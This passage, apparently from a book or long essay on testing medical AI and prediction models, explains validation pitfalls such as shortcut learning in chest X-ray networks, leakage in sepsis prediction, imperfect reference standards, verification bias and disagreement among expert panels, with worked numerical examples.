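They also criticise the rules researchers use to award that certificate. One common rule accepts a model if the 95% interval for its new c statistic includes the original value. This gives researchers an incentive to test fewer patients, because smaller studies produce wider intervals. If the original value was 0.80, a model that scored 0.70 in a small study, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.82, would pass, while one that scored 0.77 in a large study, with an interval from 0.75 to 0.79, would fail.

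The reasoning behind targeted validation is that a hospital only needs a model to work on its own patients, and a large enough local test can show that it does. Van Calster and colleagues mostly agree. They recommend a local validation before a hospital starts using a model, and accept that good calibration in a large sample shows that the estimates were right for that setting.

A model that works at a hospital may become less accurate there over time. In American veterans' hospitals, models built on patients from 2003 to predict kidney injury increasingly overestimated the risk over the following nine years. A claim about a model's accuracy at a particular hospital therefore needs a date, and someone has to keep checking the model against new patients.

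Checks on a model that predicts future illness become harder to interpret once doctors act on its predictions. Suppose the model correctly gives a group of patients a 20% risk of a complication, and their doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Only 10% have the complication, so the model appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital then lowers the estimates to match, doctors may stop treating patients who need the treatment.

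## Medical diagnosis: choosing the input variables

After choosing the patients, the tester has to decide what information the system will get about each of them, and when. An X-ray can reveal which hospital took it as well as whether the patient is ill. A medical record may contain tests that a doctor ordered because she already suspected the disease. Researchers also tend to keep only patients with complete records, although doctors often have to decide before all the results arrive. Any of these can make a system look more accurate than it will be in use.

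### X-rays that reveal their hospital

The FERET team worried that a program might match people's clothes instead of their faces, and a program that reads X-rays can take similar shortcuts. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in chest X-rays from three American sources (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). They trained a neural network on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept the images from Indiana for external validation.

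| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Share with pneumonia | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |
| Network's c statistic | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

On held-out images from NIH and Mount Sinai together, the network's c statistic was 0.931, far higher than at either hospital alone. In the pooled data, 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from NIH, so knowing the hospital was often enough to rank a random sick patient above a random healthy one. A program that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would order about 73% of these pairs correctly and tie on another 25%, with each tie counting as half. When Zech and colleagues tried this rule on the held-out images, its c statistic was 0.861.

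The researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right about more than 99.9% of the held-out images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a small metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. But removing the markers would not have been enough to hide which hospital an image came from. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of these were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

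To test whether the pneumonia network used such clues, Zech and colleagues built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Exactly 5% of every group had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | c statistic, same two hospitals | c statistic, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
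| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals differed, the better the network did on new patients from those hospitals, but it did no better in Indiana. Its apparent decline there could be chance, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

This experiment is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which has other possible explanations. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The standard for labeling an image positive was also lower at Mount Sinai, where a radiologist only had to mention pneumonia as a possibility.

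Using data from one hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network also identified, without error on 6,254 held-out images, whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. A network that relied on these differences to predict pneumonia might do well until the hospital bought new scanners.

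### Covid X-rays from separate collections

In the first year of the pandemic, many researchers trained programs to detect covid using X-rays of infected people from one source and uninfected people from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources then perfectly predicts whether a person in the data was infected. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) imitated this approach by combining 408 covid images that other people had collected from scientific articles and websites with NIH X-rays from before the pandemic.

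Their networks did very well on held-out images from this mixture but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out Spanish images and badly on the first collection, even though all the Spanish patients came from one region. The gap remained both when the researchers used simpler models and when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of covid in it, so different definitions of a covid case did not explain it.

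DeGrave and colleagues used three methods to find out what the networks relied on:

1. They made maps of the parts of each image that most affected the answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted left and right markers, image edges and shoulders.
2. They trained another program to turn uninfected X-rays into ones that resembled covid X-rays, and the reverse. It changed the lungs, but it also added and removed markers.
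3. They edited the images by hand and measured the effect on the network's answer.

The third method, in which the researchers swapped the markers between a covid image and an uninfected one, gives the most direct evidence. The network's estimated odds of covid fell by a factor of about 280 for the covid image and rose by a factor of about a million for the uninfected one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size generally had much less effect. These figures come from one pair of images, so they show that the marker can dominate the network's answer but not how often it does.

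External validation can miss shortcuts that work at both the original hospitals and the new ones. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at both. If more men than women had covid in both collections, a network could use sex to raise its score in both. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network may learn to find the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. It could then score well at hospitals all over the world and still miss the patients who need a diagnosis, because they have just arrived and don't have a tube yet.

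A shortcut can also be a real biological feature. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* describes a study of more than 8,000 samples from four types of cancer. A program meant to detect mutations in a gene called BRAF might instead detect another feature of the tumour that often accompanies them. Its predictions would then be unreliable for patients who have one without the other.

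### Entries made after doctors suspect the disease

The chest tube reveals the diagnosis because doctors insert it after making the diagnosis. Medical records contain many entries that likewise result from a diagnosis. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan divide leakage into three kinds: overlap between training and test data, inputs that the model should not have, and test cases from the wrong population. One example they give of the second kind is using blood pressure drugs to predict who has high blood pressure.

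Antibiotic orders cause the same problem in predicting sepsis. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and doctors order antibiotics for 40 of them before they meet the formal criteria. Doctors also order antibiotics for 95 of the other 950 patients. A program that raises an alert whenever somebody orders antibiotics has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a c statistic of 0.85. But its alerts give doctors no new information, and if the tester counts only alerts that come before the order, the program's sensitivity is zero.

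The antibiotic order is still an accurate record and a good input for other purposes. A researcher can use it to count last year's sepsis cases, because all of that year's orders are already in the record, or to predict which patients on antibiotics will need intensive care. It becomes leakage only when the claim is that the system warns doctors before they suspect an infection.

The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic, an American company that sells medical records software, built the model using 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, counting only predictions made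 before the onset of sepsis. Its c statistic was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83.

Some of this gap comes from a disagreement about what to measure. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes. Those codes are a poor guide to when the illness began, which is what an early warning system has to be judged against.

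*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at the same hospital, measured how much the model's score depended on timing. It used 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The model produced a new score every 20 minutes, and the researchers took each patient's highest score up to a chosen moment. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis.

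| Predictions included | c statistic | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient went home | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Counting only predictions made before the criteria were met therefore still gives the model credit for many that came too late to be useful. Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) reports a similar finding from a separate study of 226 emergency patients, in which many of the model's alerts came well after the antibiotic orders.

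Leakage may not explain the whole drop to 0.47. Less is known about a patient early in a stay, so prediction is harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its c statistic also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, though by less than Epic's. Taking each patient's highest score may also have lowered the results. A patient who stays for four days has far more chances of a high score than one whose predictions stop after five hours, and patients without sepsis usually had predictions over a longer period.

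An Epic spokesperson responded to the study in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), saying that other organisations had found that the model helped patients. That claim is compatible with Kamran and colleagues' results, since an alert could make staff act faster on a suspicion they already have. But showing that benefit would require comparing patients' outcomes, and a high c statistic from late predictions is not evidence of it.

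Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It still scored between 0.80 and 0.90 on only the predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, so it seems to depend far less on doctors' suspicions than the original did. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

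### Missing results and other machines

The new version needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour at the hospital. Following Epic's advice, Wong, Currey and colleagues ignored first-hour scores for patients without a blood count. They excluded any such patient who met the sepsis criteria within that hour, because no usable prediction was left. The next table shows the share of sepsis cases this removed and how many cases the model would have caught if each excluded case counted as a miss.

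| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share caught, among included cases | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Share caught, if excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The fair figure depends on the claim, as it does with images that a camera rejects. A hospital that wants to know what share of all its sepsis cases the model will catch needs the lower figure. The gap between the two figures depends on how quickly the hospital's laboratory works, so two hospitals with identical patients could get different results from the same model.

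Dropping incomplete records also changes which patients are in the set. For example, a model might need a lactate result, at a hospital where 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. Doctors order the test only for the patients they are worried about, 80 with sepsis and 120 without. If the researcher keeps only complete records, 200 patients remain, and 40% of them have sepsis instead of 10%. The set no longer includes the 20 patients whose sepsis nobody suspected, for whom a warning would have been most valuable.

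The effect on the score is hard to predict. The remaining patients with sepsis may be easier to detect because their illness was obvious enough to worry a doctor, but sepsis may be harder to rule out in the other remaining patients because they looked ill too. A researcher can't tell which effect is larger without scoring some of the excluded patients.

It is better to keep every eligible patient and leave missing results as they were at the time of the prediction. The system should then handle them as it will in use, for example by substituting a typical value. The tester can report separate scores for patients with and without each important result. Even then, a model that treats a missing test as a sign of health may work well where doctors order lactate only for patients they are worried about, but badly at a hospital that tests everybody on arrival.

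Inputs with the same name can also differ between hospitals, as with the clinicians who disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. Images can differ because of the scanner, the file compression or any later processing. Zech and colleagues shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, which can remove details that a radiologist would use. A tester should therefore start from the files that the hospital's scanners produce and process them exactly as the working system would.

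### Questions that a model can answer without the image

Some newer systems take both text and images. A typical test question describes a patient, shows a scan and offers several diagnoses. If the text describes a 65-year-old smoker who has lost weight and is coughing up blood, a model could choose lung cancer without using the scan. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) reports that leading models often answered medical benchmark questions correctly after the researchers removed the image.

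Such results should be compared with guessing. Suppose each question has five options, so guessing would get 20% right, and a model gets 80% right with the images and 60% without them. Without the images, the model keeps 40 of its 60 points above chance, or two thirds. The images add only 20 points, and a hospital that wants help reading scans should care more about those 20 points than about the 80%.

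A model that scores well without images may still use them when it has them. Doctors also use a patient's age and symptoms, so it would be strange to demand that a model do without this information. The high score may also be due to the questions, if their text contains too much of the answer. A low score is hard to interpret too, because a model that has always received an image may behave oddly without one.

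Replacing the image is often more informative than removing it. The tester can keep the description of the smoker but show a scan of healthy lungs to see whether the answer changes. The tester could also drop every question that a model can answer from text alone. But if the tester uses only one model to select the questions, the set will be biased against that model, as the handwriting pairs chosen with FLASH ID were biased against FLASH ID.

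### Checking the inputs

The tester should start by writing down when the system has to give its answer, such as one hour after a patient arrives. For sepsis, measuring from the time a patient meets the formal criteria may be too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met a widely used definition of sepsis. An alert 3 hours before the patient met that definition would look early in a validation study but come 4 hours after these clinicians wanted to begin treatment.

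The tester can then list when each input became available and delete any that arrived after the chosen moment. The time listed has to be when the result reached the record, because a laboratory may take an hour or more to analyse a blood sample. The remaining inputs can still reflect suspicions that staff haven't yet expressed in an order. A worried nurse may measure a patient's blood pressure every ten minutes instead of every four hours, and a model could learn from the number of measurements alone.

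Deleting or swapping an input and scoring the system again shows how much it depends on that input. But if two inputs carry the same information, deleting one may change very little. A model that loses the antibiotic orders can still use the orders for blood cultures, so the tester should also delete related inputs together. With images, it is difficult to know what to delete. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux removed everything except the lungs from X-rays before classifying them and still found signs of bias from the source of the images. The lung area itself can differ in brightness or sharpness between hospitals.

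Programs can also check a collection of images for particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports using such programs on four collections of covid X-rays. They could separate covid images from others by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a collection popular with computer scientists, but not in the three collections that medical professionals had put together. These programs detect only the shortcuts they were built to find, so a collection that passes may still contain others.

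Finally, the tester can train a program to identify the hospital, department or scanner from the inputs. Success would show that the inputs reveal the place, but not that the diagnostic system uses that information. Knowing the place helps a model rank patients only if disease rates differ between places. If they do, the tester should compare the system with a rule that uses only the place, as Zech and colleagues did, and score the system separately within each place. Even if the program can't identify the place, the system may still rely on a shortcut that every hospital shares, such as the chest tube, so the tester also needs patients whom nobody has treated yet.

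## Establishing the right answers

After choosing the cases and their inputs, a tester still needs the correct answer to each case. The procedure that supplies these answers is called the reference standard. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Mermel, 2021) describes it as "the best available method for establishing the presence or absence of the target condition". Even the best available method can give wrong answers, which affect the system's score.

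| Question | Usual reference standard | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whose face is this? | A documented identity, such as a passport or police record | One person has records under two names |
| Who wrote this page? | A sample that somebody watched the writer produce | Somebody mixes up the pages |
| What does this page say? | A transcription by a person | The person misreads a word |
| Is this lump cancer? | A biopsy | The needle misses the tumour, or pathologists disagree |
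| Was this fainting fit dangerous? | What happened to the patient afterwards | Treatment changes what happens |
| Does this scan show disease? | A panel of specialists | The specialists all make the same mistake |

A biopsy may not be conclusive, because a pathologist has to interpret the tissue. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals. Agreement between observers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

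### When the standard makes mistakes

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are sick. The reference standard finds 90% of the sick and clears 95% of the healthy.

| | Standard labels them sick | Standard labels them healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really sick | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Really healthy | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A system that is always right would flag all 100 sick people, but only 90 of them are among the 135 whom the standard labelled sick, so its sensitivity would appear to be 67%. It would clear 855 of the 865 people labelled healthy, so its specificity would appear to be about 99%. Most of the drop in sensitivity comes from the 45 healthy people whom the standard labelled sick. If half of the 1,000 people were sick, the same standard would mislabel only 25 healthy people, and the perfect system's sensitivity would appear to be 95%.

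A tester who knows the standard's error rates can correct for them. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives formulas for this. If the standard labels $L$ of $N$ people sick, and its sensitivity and specificity are $Se_R$ and $Sp_R$, the true number of sick people is

$$D = \frac{L - (1-Sp_R)\,N}{Se_R + Sp_R - 1} = \frac{135 - 0.05 \times 1{,}000}{0.85} = 100.$$

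The same calculation works for the 100 people the system flagged. The standard labelled 90 of them sick, so the number who are actually sick is $(90 - 5)/0.85 = 100$. The system found every sick person, so its corrected sensitivity is 100%.

This correction assumes that the standard's mistakes are independent of the system's. If a second system made exactly the same mistakes as the standard, it would flag the same 135 people. Its sensitivity and specificity would both appear to be 100%, although it would miss ten sick people and raise 45 false alarms. The formula would give about 151 sick people among those 135, which is impossible and shows that the assumption has failed. But if the mistakes overlapped less, the formula could give a wrong answer that is believable.

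*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* warns that an imperfect standard can therefore make a system look better or worse than it is. An imperfect standard may do less harm when the tester only wants to know which of two systems is better. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the measured difference between two tests was badly wrong only when one test tended to make the same mistakes as the standard and the other didn't.

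Researchers can create this overlap by accident. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* tested a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The researchers accepted any answer on which the program and the original radiology report agreed, and specialists reviewed only the disagreements. A clot that both had missed therefore counted as a correct negative. If 100 patients had clots and the program missed 15, including eight the radiologist had also missed, the program's sensitivity would appear to be 92% (85 of 92) instead of 85%. The specialists could also see the program's answer, which may have influenced them.

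Often nobody knows the standard's error rates. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* tested a program that looks for strokes on head scans. The researchers had kept only the readers' final agreed answers, so they couldn't measure how often the readers had disagreed. They recalculated the program's accuracy for a plausible range of error rates in the standard, with sensitivity between 95% and 99% and specificity between 97% and 99.9%. This shows how much the result depends on the agreed answers being right.

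### Missed cases that nobody checks

Many reference standards are painful, risky or expensive, so doctors use them mainly on people who already seem likely to be ill. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives prostate cancer as a typical example. Doctors measure a protein called PSA in a man's blood and recommend a biopsy only if the level is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. Few men below the threshold have a biopsy, so a study based on biopsies counts the cancers that the blood test found but hardly any that it missed, a problem called verification bias.

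Suppose 100 of 1,000 men have cancer. A test flags 70 of them, along with 180 of the 900 men without cancer, so its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 80%. If only the 250 flagged men have biopsies, the biopsies reveal just the 70 cancers that the test detected, so the test's sensitivity appears to be 100%.

Researchers can correct for this by giving the biopsy to a random sample of the men whom the test cleared. If they biopsy 75 of those 750 men, they should find about three cancers. Simply adding these results to those of the men already biopsied would still give the wrong answer, with a sensitivity of 70 out of 73, or 96%, and a specificity of 72 out of 252, or 29%. Because the researchers checked only one cleared man in ten, they have to count each of those men ten times. This gives an estimate of 30 missed cancers, a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. Lawyers use the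 same reasoning when they sample the documents that a review discarded.

Three cancers are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from roughly 45% to 92%, and finding one cancer more or fewer would move the estimate by six to eight points. With 300 biopsies instead of 75, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 80%, but about 288 of those men would have an invasive procedure that found nothing, in addition to the men the test had wrongly flagged. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* notes that the cost or invasiveness of a reference test can make it impractical or unethical to use on everyone in a screening trial. Testing only a random sample reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the men in the sample still take a risk mainly for other people's benefit.

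A less invasive way to check negative results is to wait and see whether the patients become ill. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. The researchers checked 57 of them with angiography, an invasive X-ray of the blood vessels, and relied on follow-up for the other 74. In the follow-up group, a small clot that dissolved by itself would count as a correct negative. According to the same article, using a better standard for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* says only that the error can go in either direction when two groups get different standards. That seems right, because a clot that formed after the scan could be counted as one the scan missed.

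Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found it, unrecognised, in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and another that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals. These figures are old, but any study that takes its answers from routine medical records can have the same bias.

### How a panel reaches its answer

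When no single test can settle a diagnosis, researchers often ask a panel of specialists. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed how such panels work and recommended what studies should report about them. Many reports still omit basic details. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 167 datasets used to test programs that read eye images. Of these, 17% had one labeller, 26% had two and 25% had three or more. The number was not given for the other 32%.

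The panel's rule for settling disagreements can change a system's score. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, tested programs that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists graded each photograph separately on a five-point scale from no disease to the most severe. They then discussed every photograph on which they had disagreed until they all gave the same grade. The researchers scored three versions of their program against both the original majority vote and the agreed grade, using the c statistic for moderate or worse disease:

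| Program | Majority vote | Discussion to agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final version | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Both columns used the same programs and photographs. The sharper images appear to add 0.026 under one rule and 0.018 under the other. The final version scored no lower under the discussion rule, perhaps because the researchers had chosen its settings using other photographs that specialists had graded by discussion.

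Krause and colleagues consider discussion more rigorous than a majority vote. Of the 210 photographs that the specialists graded as moderate or worse after discussion, the majority vote had missed 25, and in 22 of those the majority had seen no disease. Many signs of disease are tiny, so one specialist may notice a spot that the other two overlooked. But no independent test confirmed the agreed grades, and in a discussion the most confident person may persuade colleagues to abandon a correct grade.

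Having two panels label the same cases shows how much the answers depend on who is on the panel. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had six radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays, first alone and then in two panels of three. Majority votes agreed more often than individual readers did for all six conditions, and discussion improved agreement further for some. Two panels can still agree on a wrong answer if their members trained in the same way.

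The panel's answers can also depend on what information it has. In *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system*, specialists graded eye scans first from the current scan alone, then with earlier scans, and finally with the patient's medical records as well. If the system gets only the current scan, comparing its output with the first set of grades shows whether it reads a scan as specialists do, but the last set is a better test of whether it is right about the patient.

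Seeing a program's suggestions may change panel members' answers. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, analysed how five readers labelled 1,144 possible cell nuclei in images of breast cancer, first without suggestions and later with suggestions from a program. The system under test was a different program. Its average agreement with the readers was 54.7% both times, but in almost 20% of the paired answers a reader switched from agreeing with it to disagreeing, or the reverse. The suggestions may not have caused these switches, because the readers always worked without suggestions first and had more experience the second time. Olayinka also stresses that agreement does not establish accuracy, since a reader and a program can both be wrong.

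### Wrong labels in a famous test set

Even with a good standard, some labels will be wrong because somebody misread a page or pressed the wrong key. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in ten widely used test sets, including the handwritten digits of MNIST. They used a program to pick out the cases in each set whose labels looked most doubtful. Five online workers then examined each of these cases, or a random sample of them in the largest sets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

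The program flagged 100 of the 10,000 MNIST digits, and the workers' answers confirmed 15 errors, or 0.15%. For ten of the 15, most workers chose the digit that the program had suggested. This error rate is tiny, but the best digit-reading programs misread only about 13 digits in the whole set. A program that read those ten digits as the workers did would be marked wrong on all ten. Small differences between the best programs may therefore reflect which of them agree with the wrong labels.

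The average error rate across the ten sets was at least 3.3%, and for ImageNet it was nearly 6%. The true rates may be higher because the workers checked only the labels that the program flagged. This is another form of verification bias, and checking a random sample of the unflagged labels works here too.

Correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of models on ImageNet. But Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat the wrong labels. They calculated that if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%, the small model ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. A hospital with carelessly labelled records could therefore choose the worse of two systems because that system had learned the hospital's labelling mistakes.

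### Cases without one right answer

Sometimes specialists disagree because the image doesn't contain enough information to settle the question. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) separates this inherent uncertainty from annotation uncertainty, which comes from mistakes, inexperience or poor labelling tools. More specialists or better training can reduce annotation uncertainty, but a blurred photograph of a rash may remain ambiguous however many dermatologists look at it.

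The tester could keep only the cases on which everyone agrees, but these tend to be easier. Rikhye (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap*, reports how often a program and dermatologists had the right skin condition among their first three suggestions, for patients at clinics:

| Panel of three dermatologists | Program | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 82% | 92% |
| Two agreed | 75% | 75% |
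| All disagreed | 63% | 62% |

All three agreed on only about 30% of the data. A tester who dropped the rest would raise the program's score but learn nothing about the patients doctors most need help with.

Keeping cases on which specialists disagree limits the score that even a good doctor can reach. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a simple model. If a share $p$ of specialists choose the majority answer, another specialist of the same kind will choose it with probability $p$, so that specialist's expected accuracy is also $p$. On 100 cases that each split specialists 60 to 40, a doctor would have less than a one in 50,000 chance of scoring 80 or more. If 90% of specialists agreed on each case, the chance would be 99%.

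They compared this model with results on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists were right 95% of the time when the five had agreed and 63% of the time when they had split three to two, close to the model's prediction of 60%. The limit applies to individual specialists who vote as the panel does. A program that has learned to predict the majority could exceed it, but on closely split cases this might only mean that it has learned one panel's habits.

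Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. One task was to spot medical devices, such as tubes, on the X-rays. When the five radiologists had agreed, the other radiologists beat two leading AI models by more than 22 points on $F_1$. When the five had split three to two, four models beat the other radiologists by about four points. An average over all the X-rays would partly hide how far behind the models were on the clear cases. The drawback of separate reporting is that some levels contain very few cases.

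Lionetti and colleagues prefer soft labels, which keep the specialists' votes as shares. If three of five specialists see a disease, the case counts as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative. Let $p_i$ be the share for case $i$, with the cases in order from the highest estimated risk to the lowest, and let $n^+$ and $n^-$ be the sums of all the positive and negative shares. The soft version of the c statistic is

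$$\frac{1}{n^+ n^-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j<i} p_j\,(1-p_i).$$

If a system ranks three patients with shares of 1, 0.6 and 0 in that order, the sum is $0.4 + 1 + 0.6 = 2$ and $n^+ n^- = 1.6 \times 1.4 = 2.24$, so the score is 0.89. No other order would score higher. With majority labels, the same ranking would get a perfect score of 1.

On several collections of medical images, soft labels lowered the scores and often changed which program ranked first. Soft labels also made the rankings vary less when Lionetti and colleagues resampled the specialists' votes. They ask the makers of validation sets to publish every vote so that others can do these calculations. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) also favours soft labels, arguing that a majority vote hides disagreement.

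One objection to soft labels is that they treat mistakes as real doubt. In the retinopathy study, discussion revealed disease that most of the panel had overlooked, and soft labels would have recorded those photographs as mostly healthy. Stutz and colleagues partly address this with a statistical model that includes an assumption about how reliable the specialists are. They use it to generate many plausible sets of answers and score the system against each, which gives a range of scores. In their study of skin conditions, changing the assumed reliability moved the scores by several percentage points.

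These methods need enough votes per case. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes research which found that three to five raters per example are too few for a reliable AI benchmark and recommended at least ten. A total of about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the tester divides them well between examples and raters. For majority votes, more examples with fewer raters each work better.

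A later outcome can settle some cases that specialists can't. *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, a study of patients who had fainted, used follow-up because fainting has no independent reference standard. The researchers accepted a diagnosis if the first doctor, a research doctor and the diagnosis after a year of follow-up all agreed. Otherwise, a cardiologist, a neurologist and an internist reviewed everything known about the patient. Olayinka argues that a claim about biological accuracy needs an independent standard designed for that purpose, because agreement with readers can't establish it. But following patients takes time, and some cases remain ambiguous. For example, a patient who got better might have had a mild illness or an effective treatment.

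### Answers that are partly right

Testers also have to decide how to score an answer that is nearly right. Suppose a system transcribes 100 surnames. It gets 80 exactly right, gets one letter wrong in each of another 15, and garbles the other five. Its accuracy is 80% if a name must be perfect and 95% if one wrong letter is acceptable. The higher figure is fair for family historians whose search tool tolerates one wrong letter, but not for a clerk who copies the names onto certificates.

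Medical grades have an order, so a tester can penalise large mistakes more than small ones. Krause and colleagues used a measure called quadratic-weighted kappa,

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the number of images that the panel graded $i$ and the system graded $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance. A mistake of two grades costs four times as much as a mistake of one. Their final program matched the panel's grade on 86% of 1,813 images and was within one grade on 97%, with a weighted kappa of 0.84.

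A mistake of one grade can still change what happens to a patient. The program graded 74 of the 125 mild cases as moderate. If a clinic sends everyone with moderate disease to a specialist, these are 74 unnecessary referrals, although the weighted kappa counts each as a small mistake. The clinic should also ask for the sensitivity and specificity at the grade where it starts referring patients.

If the system gives a list of possible diagnoses, the tester can count it as right when the correct one is among the first three, as in the dermatology table. That suits a doctor who will consider the whole list, but it gives first and third place the same credit. Stutz and colleagues also use average overlap, which calculates the share of entries two lists have in common at each length, then averages those shares. Suppose specialists rank eczema first, psoriasis second and ringworm third, and a system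 swaps the first two. The lists have nothing in common at length one and contain the same diagnoses at lengths two and three, so the average overlap is 67%. The system would score zero if only its first answer counted and 100% if any of the first three did. The tester should choose the measure before seeing the results, because a seller who chooses afterwards will probably report the 100%.

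## Testing the system where it will be used

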